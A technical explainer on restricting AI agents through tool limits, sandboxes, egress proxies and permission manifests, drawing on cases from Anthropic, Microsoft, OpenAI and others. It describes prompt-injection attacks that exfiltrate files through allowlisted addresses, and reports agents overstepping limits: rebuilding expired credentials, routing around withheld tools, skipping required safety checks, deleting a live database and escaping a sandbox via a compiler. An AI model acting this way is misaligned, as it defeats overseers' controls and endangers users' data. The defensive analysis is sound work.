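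No amount of engineering lets restrictions distinguish a good use of a permitted action from a bad one. A payment system can refuse any refund above £100, but it can't verify a customer's claim that a sofa arrived damaged. Anthropic met the same problem in its Claude Cowork product, which has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Outside researchers showed that a hijacked agent could upload a user's files to an attacker's account through that connection, because the software's rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's address.

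An agent also needs judgement about matters its designers did not foresee. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers respond to security incidents. It could read logs, post in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 Anthropic upgraded the model from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any engineer had arrived. It then messaged a second agent, which could write code, to ask for a fix.

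An engineer reviewed the fix before it went live, and Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, takes the episode as evidence that the controls worked. They did stop unreviewed code from reaching customers. But the first agent could get code changed through its permission to post messages, which nobody had intended. Its tool list left the model to judge whether to do so. Clinton advises setting limits without assuming that today's model is too weak to find a way round them.

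Restrictions can also have faults. An outside tester gave Fable 5.1 a sandbox with access to a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files from outside the sandbox. Anthropic found no sign that the model had been looking for a way out, and judged the incident minor. The tester has since fixed the flaw. Flaws are easier to fix in a sandbox than in a model because, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase a blocked instruction in endless ways.

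### What each layer can do

A limit in the environment can rule out an outcome if engineers build it correctly. If the retailer's software returns only the verified customer's records, an attacker cannot get another customer's address from it, however many hostile emails they send. The retailer can check this before launch by testing the database permissions, without predicting what attackers might write. In Clinton's example, an administrator who worries that an agent will delete the production database can remove the delete action from its tools. The administrator would also have to look for other routes, since an agent that controls an engineer's browser or command line might delete the database that way.

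Robustness helps protect against misuse of the actions that the agent is still allowed to take. Database permissions can't stop an agent from promising a refund the retailer doesn't offer, but a robust model can ignore a planted sentence that asks for the promise. It can also notice when a request makes no sense even though it breaks no rule. When a task needs broad access, the product can't have tight limits, and the model's resistance to manipulation may be most of its protection.

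## How are tools and write access withheld?

Deployers can withhold tools and write access at several points between the model and the systems it acts on. The methods range in strictness from removing an action entirely to leaving it available but making the damage repairable. Each method relies on different software to enforce the limit and covers only the requests that pass through that software.

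### Fewer tools and narrower tools

The simplest way to withhold a tool is to leave it off the agent's list. The harness, the program that runs the agent's loop and carries out the model's requests, enforces this limit.

An agent denied one tool may still get the same result through another. A shell is the extreme case, because it runs any command the model types. An agent with a shell can delete files, contact websites and start other programs even if it has no separate tools for those things, so withholding those tools limits it very little. Its commands can also use any passwords and access keys stored where the shell runs. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a coding agent that needs a shell to run tests. An attacker plants instructions in a project's documentation, and the agent follows them, sending the company's credentials to the attacker even though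 every tool works as designed.

The harness is poorly suited to preventing this. *Blast Radius Is the Permission Model* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that controls inside an application can't track what happens once the agent starts a separate process. The limits on a shell have to come from the operating system or the sandbox around it.

Agents also use a shell when they don't need one. Goel gave a GPT-5.1 agent five tools, including a shell, and a task that required only reading and writing files. The agent went beyond the task in four of ten runs. It never did so when an allowlist excluded the unnecessary tools. Successful runs fell from seven to six, too small a difference to show that the allowlist reduced the success rate.

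A developer who can't remove a tool can often replace it with a narrower one. KodeKloud, which trains cloud engineers, advises that every input to a tool should be "a value, not an instruction". For example, a tool that restarts a service takes the service's name as its input and cannot delete anything, even if an attacker fully controls the model. The tool's code enforces this limit by checking the inputs before acting on them.

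Checking a tool's inputs doesn't stop the agent from choosing the wrong permitted value, such as the name of a service that was working. It can also be hard to decide in advance how narrow a tool should be. In a talk at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for developers, Jain describes an agent that investigates outages and needs messages from several Slack channels. Jain proposes building a tool for that investigation that returns only conversations about the incident. Something still has to judge whether each request belongs to the task, and a sandbox will enforce that judgement even if it is wrong.

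### Read-only access, wrappers and copies

A deployer can let an agent read a system but not change it. The database or cloud platform enforces this by checking the permissions of the agent's account on every request. The limit therefore applies to shell commands as well as to the tools in the agent's list, provided the agent can't find a more powerful account.

Read-only access does not prevent leaks, and an employee may still act on the agent's bad advice. Read-only access can also encourage deployers to let the agent read more. Microsoft's guide *Preparing Your IIS VM for Azure SRE Agent* (November 2026) covers read-only use of an agent that diagnoses faults in customers' cloud systems. On one customer's web server, the quality of the diagnosis depended less on the model than on the evidence available to it. The agent quickly found the cause of a fault when it had the logs, disk measurements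 and configuration changes, and did worse when any of them was missing.

When an agent has to make changes, a wrapper can hide the underlying system from it. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago. They recommend giving an agent one tool that takes an image at a chosen location. The wrapper's code moves the motors, operates the shutters and reads the detector in a fixed order, and checks the limits, so the agent doesn't need to do these steps itself. A wrapper fails if the agent can reach the equipment another way. Du and colleagues would keep direct access to devices as an "escape hatch" for diagnosis and set-up, and an agent with that access could bypass the wrapper.

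Another option is to give the agent a copy of the system. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to tianpan.co, the fixes that mattered were automatically separating the development database from the live one and adding a mode in which the agent only plans. With separate databases, the same mistake would destroy only development data.

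Work done on a copy has to reach the real system, and whatever moves it there has write access. Goel warns that an agent in a tight sandbox may be able to start an automated release process that runs with much broader privileges. The agent could then change the live product through that process without direct access to it.

### Credentials for a single task

Anyone who steals a long-lived password can use it for months. A credential issuer can instead create a short-lived token when a task starts, with only the permissions the task needs. The service that receives the token enforces its permissions and expiry.

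The token can still be misused within its scope until it expires. If an attacker hijacks the retailer's agent while it holds a ten-minute token for refunds, the attacker has up to ten minutes to order refunds. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there. Security teams also have to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

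### The confused deputy

An agent with broad credentials can end up using them for someone who has fewer rights. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes this problem in a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own system folder, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

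The compiler had authority from both the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which it was using for a particular write. Checking for forbidden file names would not have worked for long, because new sensitive files kept appearing and some requests to write in the folder were legitimate. Hardy's solution was a "capability" in an older, technical sense, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for that file.

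Goel describes the modern version, in which a company gives an assistant access to all its source code so that it can help every developer. When a developer who isn't allowed to see a project asks about it, the assistant fetches the files using its own permissions. An attacker who takes over one junior account can then reach everything the assistant can.

The usual remedy is to give the agent the same permissions as the user. The agent presents an "on-behalf-of" token, and each service refuses any action the user could not take directly. Companies need extra infrastructure to manage these tokens, and some tasks fail because the user's rights are too narrow.

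Mirrored permissions solve Hardy's problem when the user gives the instructions, but not when the instructions come from something the agent reads. If a manager at the retailer asks the agent to summarise complaints, the agent has the manager's rights while it reads strangers' emails. The rule David C endorses would reduce its rights to those of the strangers, but then it could do little else for the manager in the same session.

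### Actions that someone can undo

The least restrictive method lets the agent act but ensures that someone can reverse the result. For example, a storage system can keep earlier versions of every file and deny the agent permission to delete them. Du and colleagues recommend versioning tools and instructions, so that staff can return to an earlier release, and requiring human confirmation for irreversible actions.

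Reversing an agent's changes doesn't recover leaked data or undo an outage that customers have already experienced. Someone also has to notice the damage before reversing it, and an altered configuration file can affect other programs long after the agent has finished.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Each permission may look reasonable by itself and still be dangerous in combination with others. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, sets a limit on combinations. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

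- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, a person or another reliable check must at least supervise it.

Meta gives three hypothetical agents besides its email assistant:

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How Meta limits the third |
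|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent opens only web addresses returned by trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins and little private data |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter checks who wrote each piece of material before the agent reads it |

The travel assistant complies partly because a person clicks to confirm, and Meta acknowledges that users may do so blindly.

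An agent can also change its combination during a session. It might browse the internet with A and C, then gain access to internal systems after the software switches off its outside communication. Meta makes the switch one-way because text from the web stays in the agent's context. If communication were restored, an attacker's instructions in that text could lead the agent to send out internal data.

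Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair as "safe". He argued that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data, and that an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

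The reply works, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what "sensitive" means. Suppose the retailer's agent reads strangers' emails and can cancel orders, but can't see any customer records. A developer who takes B to mean confidential data would count two properties and approve the design. On Ayzenberg's reading, the order system is sensitive, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision.

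### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's experience with its Azure SRE Agent shows how several of these methods work together. SRE (site reliability engineering) is the work of keeping online services running. In August 2026, after the agent had been in production for a year, Microsoft published an account of four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led it to redesign the agent.

In an early test, the agent's temporary GitHub login expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login process and got a researcher to complete it, then saved the new credentials for later. In another case, it had no tool for reading images, so it used the open network to send a test screenshot to a free text-recognition website, which was a worse way to do the job than the withheld tool. The agent also found a customer's password and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.

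The last incident was an error of judgement. The agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine and releasing its hardware. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead through a route that the approval policy did not cover.

Originally, the harness shared a machine with the tools, the credentials and the model's code. The agent could inspect the software that was supposed to restrain it, and might have altered it. Microsoft moved the harness to a separate, trusted runtime. The model's code now runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. The agent can install packages and start programs there, but it cannot reach the rules, the login process or the software that supplies its tools.

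Microsoft also moved credentials out of the agent's environment. Tools receive a placeholder, and a proxy outside the microVM exchanges it for a real, short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. For example, the agent can't use a placeholder for one repository to send code to another.

A third control limits what the agent can do without human approval. The agent can currently read freely, but a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. Microsoft considers this safe but crude, because restarting a test machine is routine and needs the same approval as restarting a critical one, which could be a disaster. The company is building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions would then run unattended.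 Because the guard has to judge whether an action is wise, it could mistakenly allow a harmful action that a missing permission would have blocked.

The fourth control addresses the confused deputy problem, in which a user gets an agent to use authority that the user lacks. One agent serves a whole team, so the user's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available before the model starts reasoning. The environment can restrict the user's authority further, but the agent can never expand it. The same rule applies to shared memory, because otherwise a junior user could teach the agent a behavior that later affects an administrator's session.

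Microsoft says restriction is "only half the answer" because if an agent needs approval for every meaningful action, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. It wants limits strong enough that the agent can safely do more by itself. The argument is sensible, but the production system still requires approval for every change, and the guard that would relax that requirement is the least settled part of the design. The account also gives no failure rates from before or after the redesign.

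Some gaps appeared even after the redesign. The agent could take one blocked action through a different channel, and an outside tool provider could expand what its tools did after Microsoft had approved them. The restrictions also depend on customers' settings. The August account describes outgoing traffic as blocked by default, but in June Microsoft's product documentation listed "Unrestricted" as the default network mode. Microsoft recommended that mode only for short-lived development or testing without sensitive data. It may have changed the default in between.

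### Gateways for scientific instruments

Du and colleagues propose a more rigid design for scientific facilities, where a bad command can damage equipment or endanger people. Many of these facilities run their instruments through EPICS, a control system that represents each setting or reading as a named channel. A dedicated gateway between the agent's computer and EPICS would let the agent read selected channels and write only to those a particular workflow needs.

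The gateway's limits would apply whatever harness or script the agent used, and changing the agent's code could not remove them. Microsoft's planned guard would check case by case whether a change is safe, whereas the facility's staff would list the permitted channels in advance. Listing them in advance is easier for a repeated measurement than for an unfamiliar cloud outage.

Naming the channels doesn't ensure that the agent writes sensible values to them. Du and colleagues therefore also propose enforcing limits on movement, speed and exposure, in the instrument's firmware or control software where possible. A shared lock would stop an agent and a scientist from commanding the same instrument at once, and a human operator could always override the agent.

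### Permission manifests for outside tools

Companies also connect agents to tools that other people wrote. Many of these use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, and it often runs on the user's own computer with all the privileges of the agent's software. Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound, which gives each server a manifest, or list of permissions, like the one for a phone app.

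The researchers first needed a standard vocabulary for these permissions. To build it, they matched each of 16 uses of agents from the research literature to Android permissions. They then compared the result with Apple's permission system for Mac computers, dropped phone-only items, and merged overlapping ones. Finally, they added permissions that desktop programs need, such as running system commands and reading environment variables, which often hold access keys.

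Developers can write a manifest themselves or have AgentBound draft one. A language model reads the server's code and documentation several times, each time drafting a list of the permissions the server needs, with a reason for each. A second model combines the drafts into one manifest. The software rejects any permission outside the vocabulary, and the developer reviews the result. Developers accepted 17 of the 21 generated manifests they judged.

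A manifest lists general permissions, such as reading files or using the network. Developers can also specify fixed details in it, such as the only web address a server contacts. When the agent runs, the user narrows the other permissions to a particular folder or address. AgentBound then starts the server in a container, an isolated environment with no privileges at first. It makes only the approved folders and environment variables available, and firewall rules block all unapproved addresses. If the agent requests a type of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops the run.

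Most of the protection comes from narrowing general permissions to specific folders and addresses. Of the manifests that AgentBound drafted for 296 popular servers, 83% included outgoing network access and 74% included reading files, so many servers have both permissions needed to steal a file. A malicious developer could also write a manifest with broad permissions for a malicious server. The container would enforce whatever the user approved, so the user's choice of folders and addresses matters as much as the container.

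AgentBound cannot stop an attack that stays within the approved permissions. In one test, a server that supposedly told the time had a tool description instructing the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server. The payment went to the wrong recipient over a permitted connection.

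## How is network access cut, and what still gets through?

Deployers usually cut network access by removing the sandbox's direct route out and sending any permitted traffic through a separate program that checks its destination against an allowlist. Data can still leave through any address on that list, and through any part of the agent that runs outside the sandbox.

### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

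Isolation separates a program from the host, the computer it runs on. Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines differ mainly in how much of the host the program still shares. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, which can allow or refuse the request.

A process sandbox is the lightest of the three. The program runs on the host as usual, but the kernel blocks any request that breaks a set of rules, such as a request to write outside one folder. The rules also apply to every program it starts, so they can restrict an agent's shell commands even when the harness no longer tracks them. Macs have a built-in process sandbox called Seatbelt, and Linux users often use bubblewrap.

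A container gives the program its own files, list of running processes and network settings. From the inside it looks like a separate computer, but it still uses the host's kernel. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that a flaw in a shared kernel could give code in a sandbox or container full control of the host. Coding agents run whatever code they write, so an attacker who hijacks one can target the kernel directly.

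A virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles requests from the code inside instead of the host's kernel. A hypervisor is the software that gives the virtual machine a share of the physical hardware. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines where possible and notes that the extra delay is often small compared with the model's response time. gVisor is a compromise that puts a substitute kernel between a container and the host's kernel. It is safer than a plain container but may be weaker than a virtual machine.

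| Type | What the program has to itself | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Only a set of rules | The kernel, installed software and any files the rules leave open |
| Container | Files, process list and network settings | The kernel and any folders the deployer connects |
| Container with gVisor | The same, plus a substitute kernel | The real kernel for a smaller range of requests, and any connected folders |
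| Virtual machine | Files, processes, network settings and a kernel | The hardware, the hypervisor and any connected folders |

Strong kernel isolation doesn't stop leaks if the network is open. Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code says that any set-up with outgoing network access can still leak whatever the agent can read. Two companies that rent out ready-made sandboxes for running AI-written code, E2B and Novita AI, leave internet access on by default, so deployers have to switch it off themselves.

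Network limits also depend on file limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with network access could send out the keys to a programmer's other systems. An agent with no network access but unrestricted use of the file system could escape the sandbox and regain network access, for example by altering a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs.

### How egress control works

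Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's sandbox describes egress control in enough detail to follow a single connection:

1. The operating system removes the direct route out. On Linux, the command runs in a network space of its own that isn't connected to the real network. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks nearly every connection except the one to the proxy.
2. The proxy, a program that forwards traffic for others, runs outside the sandbox. It receives the command's request to contact a particular host, such as example.com.
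3. The proxy checks the host's name against an allowlist, which starts empty, and a list of hosts it must always refuse. If the name is on neither list, the proxy refuses the connection or waits for a decision, depending on the settings.
4. For a permitted name, the proxy looks up the numerical address behind it. If the name leads only to the user's own machine or certain other local addresses, the proxy normally refuses, since private services may be listening there.

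A program that ignores the proxy can't connect at all. This is safe, but it breaks useful software. Most database drivers connect directly, so they don't work in the sandbox even when the database's address is on the allowlist. The documented workaround is to run the command outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access and no network limit.

The proxy doesn't normally decrypt traffic, so it can't verify the hostname it is given. Code inside the sandbox may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more, but it takes more work to set up and can read everything that passes through it. An attacker can also send data out through address lookups, because each lookup sends a small message to an outside server. NVIDIA advises limiting lookups to trusted servers.

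Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it under separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. Limiting shell commands to one domain therefore doesn't stop the web-fetching tool from contacting others. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox that wraps the entire program.

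### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's May 2026 engineering account describes a different design for each of its three main agent products. The company chose each design based on where the agent works and how well its typical user can judge what the agent is doing.

The chat product, claude.ai, can write and run code, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files last only for the session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so it can do very little damage there, but it also can't work directly on the user's files. Most of the security work before launch was the conventional work of protecting Anthropic's servers and keeping customers' sessions apart. The product can also call connectors, which the container doesn't limit.

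Claude Code works on a programmer's own machine, where a coding agent is most useful. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and within weeks Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic then added a process sandbox, where commands can write to the project folder and the network is off until someone permits an address. Inside the sandbox, the agent mostly runs without asking.

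Cowork does general office work on the user's computer. Few of its users can read shell commands, so approval prompts would offer them little protection. Anthropic instead built a virtual machine that could access only a folder chosen by the user and Claude's own settings folder. The chosen folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable with deletion blocked. Passwords and keys stay in the host's credential store. The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, but Anthropic later moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside.

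| Product | Blast radius | Cost | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | A short start-up, and no access to the user's files | Nothing for each action |
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | The project folder | Little delay, but some tools don't work | Enough knowledge to judge shell commands |
| Cowork | The chosen folder | Starting a full virtual machine | A sensible choice of folder and connectors |

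The entries for blast radius follow Anthropic's summary, which is too favourable to Claude Code. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder and a few other places, but they can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. The file rules therefore limit what the agent can damage much more than what it can steal. Unless the user blocks those reads, the network rules are the main barrier to a hijacked agent sending out the user's credentials.

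Claude Code and the original Cowork also differed in who could make exceptions. Software outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. A persuasive attack or a tired user can let a command escape this way, although an administrator can switch the option off. In Cowork's original design, no component could grant an exception, so an attacker could not obtain one through persuasion.

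Anthropic concludes that the less a user can oversee an agent, the stronger its isolation should be. At the furniture retailer, a programmer who maintains the website might reasonably use Claude Code with approval prompts for unusual commands, but a sales manager who wants an agent to sort invoices needs a limit that doesn't depend on approvals.

### Fewer prompts in exchange for a boundary

After Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code, approval prompts fell by 84%. The restriction let the agent do more on its own because many actions no longer needed a person's approval. A programmer has less reason to inspect a command before it runs if it can't write outside the project or contact an unknown server.

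The figure measures interruptions in Anthropic's internal testing, according to *Beyond Permission Prompts*. Programmers at other companies might see a larger or smaller fall, depending on how often their work needs to reach a new address. Anthropic did not report whether people read the remaining 16 prompts more carefully, which is much of the reason for wanting fewer.

The change also removes some oversight. With automatic approval on, a sandboxed command can rewrite project files without a prompt, even in a mode where the agent's file-editing tool would need approval. A programmer who keeps earlier versions can undo a bad edit, so the convenience is often worth the risk, but less so if the folder holds the only copy of something.

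Anthropic publishes an example container for Claude Code with a firewall that blocks unapproved addresses, and says this set-up can support unattended work, where the agent runs without permission prompts. It warns against relying on the shell sandbox alone for this, because the file tools and MCP servers would still run outside the sandbox.

### What other products permit by default

Defaults matter more than available settings because most projects in public code keep the default permissions for their agents. The table shows the defaults given in the vendors' documentation in late 2026.

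| Product | Default network access | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, on the user's machine | Sandbox off, so permission rules decide | An approved command can contact any address |
| Claude Code, in Anthropic's cloud | A default allowlist | The allowlist permits everything at its addresses |
| OpenAI Codex, on the user's machine | Off for commands | A user can switch on the network without any filter |
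| OpenAI Codex, in OpenAI's cloud | On during set-up, then off | A user can permit a long preset list or the whole internet |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended allowlist | The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers |
| ChatGPT | Lockdown Mode off | The user or an administrator has to switch it on |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the strictest default of the local products here. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says commands run in an operating-system sandbox with no network access and can write only to the active workspace. Codex can still search the web, but it normally gets results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of from live pages. That reduces the chance of encountering a recently planted attack, though OpenAI still tells users not to trust the results.

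Codex has one setting that turns on network access and another that filters traffic, so turning on only the first gives commands unrestricted access. A user who needs to download one software package could easily do this and assume that the sandbox still limits where the agent connects.

When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, a set-up script first installs the software the project needs, using full internet access and any required passwords. The system then removes the passwords and cuts the connection before the agent starts. Many coding tasks need the internet only to install things, so the agent keeps most of its usefulness. This approach doesn't help when a task turns out to need another package halfway through.

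For those tasks, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* offers a preset list of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need. The list includes github.com, google.com and azure.com, which each host a wide range of services. Anthropic's documentation gives github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to let data out. OpenAI (2026) describes a tighter policy for the company's internal use of Codex, which permits expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The sample settings automatically allow only a Microsoft login address and OpenAI's own domains.

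GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on code in a temporary environment, has a firewall on by default. GitHub always permits the hosts that Copilot uses to work with GitHub, and the recommended allowlist adds sources of software packages, container images and web browsers. If the firewall blocks a request, a warning on the agent's proposed code change shows the address and the command that tried to reach it, which a reviewer might otherwise miss.

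The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, so MCP servers and set-up steps can connect anywhere. GitHub says that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall and advises customers not to treat it as a complete solution. Each project's administrators can also extend the allowlist or turn the firewall off, unless the organisation's owners change that default.

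### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI took a different approach for ChatGPT, whose users are mostly not programmers and which has many features that depend on the web. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting for people and organisations that handle sensitive data. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages and may stop ChatGPT from showing images in ordinary answers. It also turns off agent mode and deep research, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files to analyse, though users can still upload files.

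These cuts target the last part of the lethal trifecta, the route by which data can leave. OpenAI says Lockdown Mode doesn't keep malicious instructions out of what ChatGPT reads. A sentence planted in an uploaded contract could still make ChatGPT's summary wrong, but the contract's text would have fewer ways to reach the attacker. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode stops every leak, partly because connected apps may remain available.

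On personal and small business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when either conflicts with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off every app, so an administrator has to decide which ones are safe. OpenAI advises against any app action whose effects an attacker might see. If the retailer's finance team used Lockdown Mode with an app that posts to a channel shared with suppliers, data could leave through that channel.

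People can also turn the mode off for a single chat, and it has no effect on Codex's network access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that OpenAI has extended the mode to personal accounts, including free ones. OpenAI still says the mode isn't meant for everyone, which is fair because users lose several of the features that make ChatGPT more than a chatbot. But this leaves ordinary users to judge for themselves when their data is sensitive enough to need it.

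### An allowed address allows everything at that address

A flaw in Cowork let a hijacked agent upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, even though the isolation was working as designed. The agent's instructions came from a malicious file in the user's folder. The proxy checked the upload's destination and allowed it because Anthropic's address was on the allowlist.

The rule checked that the traffic was going to Anthropic, but not whose account would receive the files. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, and now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant". Permitting an address gives the agent every function available there, including ones nobody had in mind when they added the address.

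Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding another proxy, this one inside the virtual machine. It passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the credential issued for that session, so a request using an attacker's credential fails. Anthropic couldn't easily check this on its servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other customer's software.

The same problem arises with any address that many people share. A code-hosting site stores the retailer's projects and also a thief's. A file-storage service accepts uploads to any account the sender has the password for. Companies can easily miss the danger because they tend to allow an address for one harmless purpose. For example, the retailer might let its support agent contact a courier's website to check deliveries. If the site also lets account holders save names and addresses for future parcels, a hijacked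 agent might be able to store the retailer's customer list in an attacker's account.

Vendors offer several ways to narrow an allowlist entry. Copilot's firewall can permit one section of a website instead of the whole domain. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, a separate tool for agents in containers, can do the same by decrypting the traffic. Codex's cloud version can limit the agent to the types of web request meant for reading and block those that normally upload or change something. But a read request can still carry stolen data in its URL, so this limit works best when the attacker can't see the requests that a permitted site receives.

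Checking the account, as Anthropic now does, addresses the problem most directly. This was practical for Anthropic because it controls both Cowork and the service Cowork connects to. The retailer might not be able to do the same for the courier's website, but it could give the agent a narrow tool that takes an order number, contacts the courier with the retailer's own login and returns the delivery date. The agent would then need no general access to the site.

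Anthropic also concludes that established sandbox components deserve more trust than custom ones, because skilled attackers have already spent years testing them. The hypervisor, gVisor and the other established components held up across its products, while the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed. This evidence covers only the faults that people found and reported at one company, so it can't show that the older components have none. It does suggest that a deployer with limited time should check its own additions first.

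### Settings that fail without warning

A restriction works only if the software applies it. Large companies often set rules for all their programmers' agents in one central file. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) describes such a file for Copilot. Copilot clients that support the file fetch it when the user logs in, refresh it every hour and let it override the user's own settings.

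In September 2026 GitHub released a validator that checks this file for mistakes. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* quotes GitHub's explanation that badly formed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". An administrator could have saved a rule and had no sign that it wasn't working. Neither company gives a figure for how often this happened. Convective is a consultancy that sells help with such systems.

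A validator can catch a misplaced comma, but every version of the product also has to read the rules. When GitHub extended the central file to Copilot's desktop app and cloud agent in July 2026, it warned customers that "your governance is only as strong as its least-covered surface" (GitHub, 2026). A company could have restricted the command-line version while its programmers used an app that didn't read the file.

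Products also differ in what they do when they can't enforce a limit. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. On Windows the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment, so commands that run directly on Windows have no sandbox. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start when the sandbox is unavailable. Copilot's local sandbox, released in September 2026, stops with an error when it can't apply its limits, according to Convective. Stopping is safer but more annoying for programmers, which may be why vendors don't always choose it.

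Anthropic's separate sandbox program, which can wrap an entire agent, takes a third approach. If its settings file is missing and the user hasn't named another, it starts with the network blocked and writing confined to a few folders. These defaults are safe but aren't the policy the user wrote, and Anthropic warns users not to treat starting without an error as proof that their settings loaded.

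Some limits take effect only after the agent has already acted on untrusted material. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on material in a project before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the most direct case, the agent loaded a project's settings at startup, so an attacker who had written those settings could run code on the user's machine. Anthropic now loads the settings only after the user accepts the project.

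Operators can test the limits from the agent's side. Convective recommends having the agent try to read a forbidden folder, reach a blocked address and use a credential it shouldn't have, and repeating these attempts after every change. Claude Code's documentation describes a similar check, but warns that commands users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox, so typing a forbidden command won't show what the agent can do. Willison complains more generally that vendors rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them, though he made an exception for Anthropic's account.

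### Isolation that blinds the security team

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on their computers. It monitors running programs for signs of an attack, such as an unfamiliar process reading password files, and alerts the security team. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that kept Claude away from the rest of the computer also kept the security software out, so all the activity inside looked like one opaque program from the host.

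Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* confirms that this results from the design. It also says that Cowork's activity doesn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs or in the data feed that companies use for compliance. Administrators can export Cowork's event records to their own monitoring systems, but Anthropic acknowledges that retrieving logs afterwards isn't the same as watching live. A company that has to prove what happened on every computer may find a weaker sandbox easier to accept.

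The agent's logs can fill part of the gap, and they are sometimes more useful than the security software. At OpenAI, an endpoint alert might show that Codex started an unusual process. The agent's logs then show what the user asked for, which tool calls the agent made, who approved them, and what the network proxy allowed or blocked. OpenAI uses an AI system to sort through these logs and pass its analysis to the security team, but in the product it sells, log export is off until the customer enables it.

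Ashley Kingscote, a security engineer who surveyed the available tools in *Sandboxing and AI* (2026), thinks that several layers of isolation, with monitoring throughout, are replacing the single sandbox. The hard part is then sorting through millions of signals quickly enough to act on them. This approach suits an organisation that tests dangerous models better than it suits a business such as a furniture retailer, and Kingscote accepts that ready-made sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a programmer's machine.

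An egress proxy is a natural place to monitor traffic, because all permitted traffic passes through it even when nobody can see inside the virtual machine. Its log is good for detecting attempts to reach forbidden addresses, but much less useful when an attacker uses a permitted one, because it then records a successful request to a service the company approved.

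## How is sensitive data withheld, and what if the task needs it?

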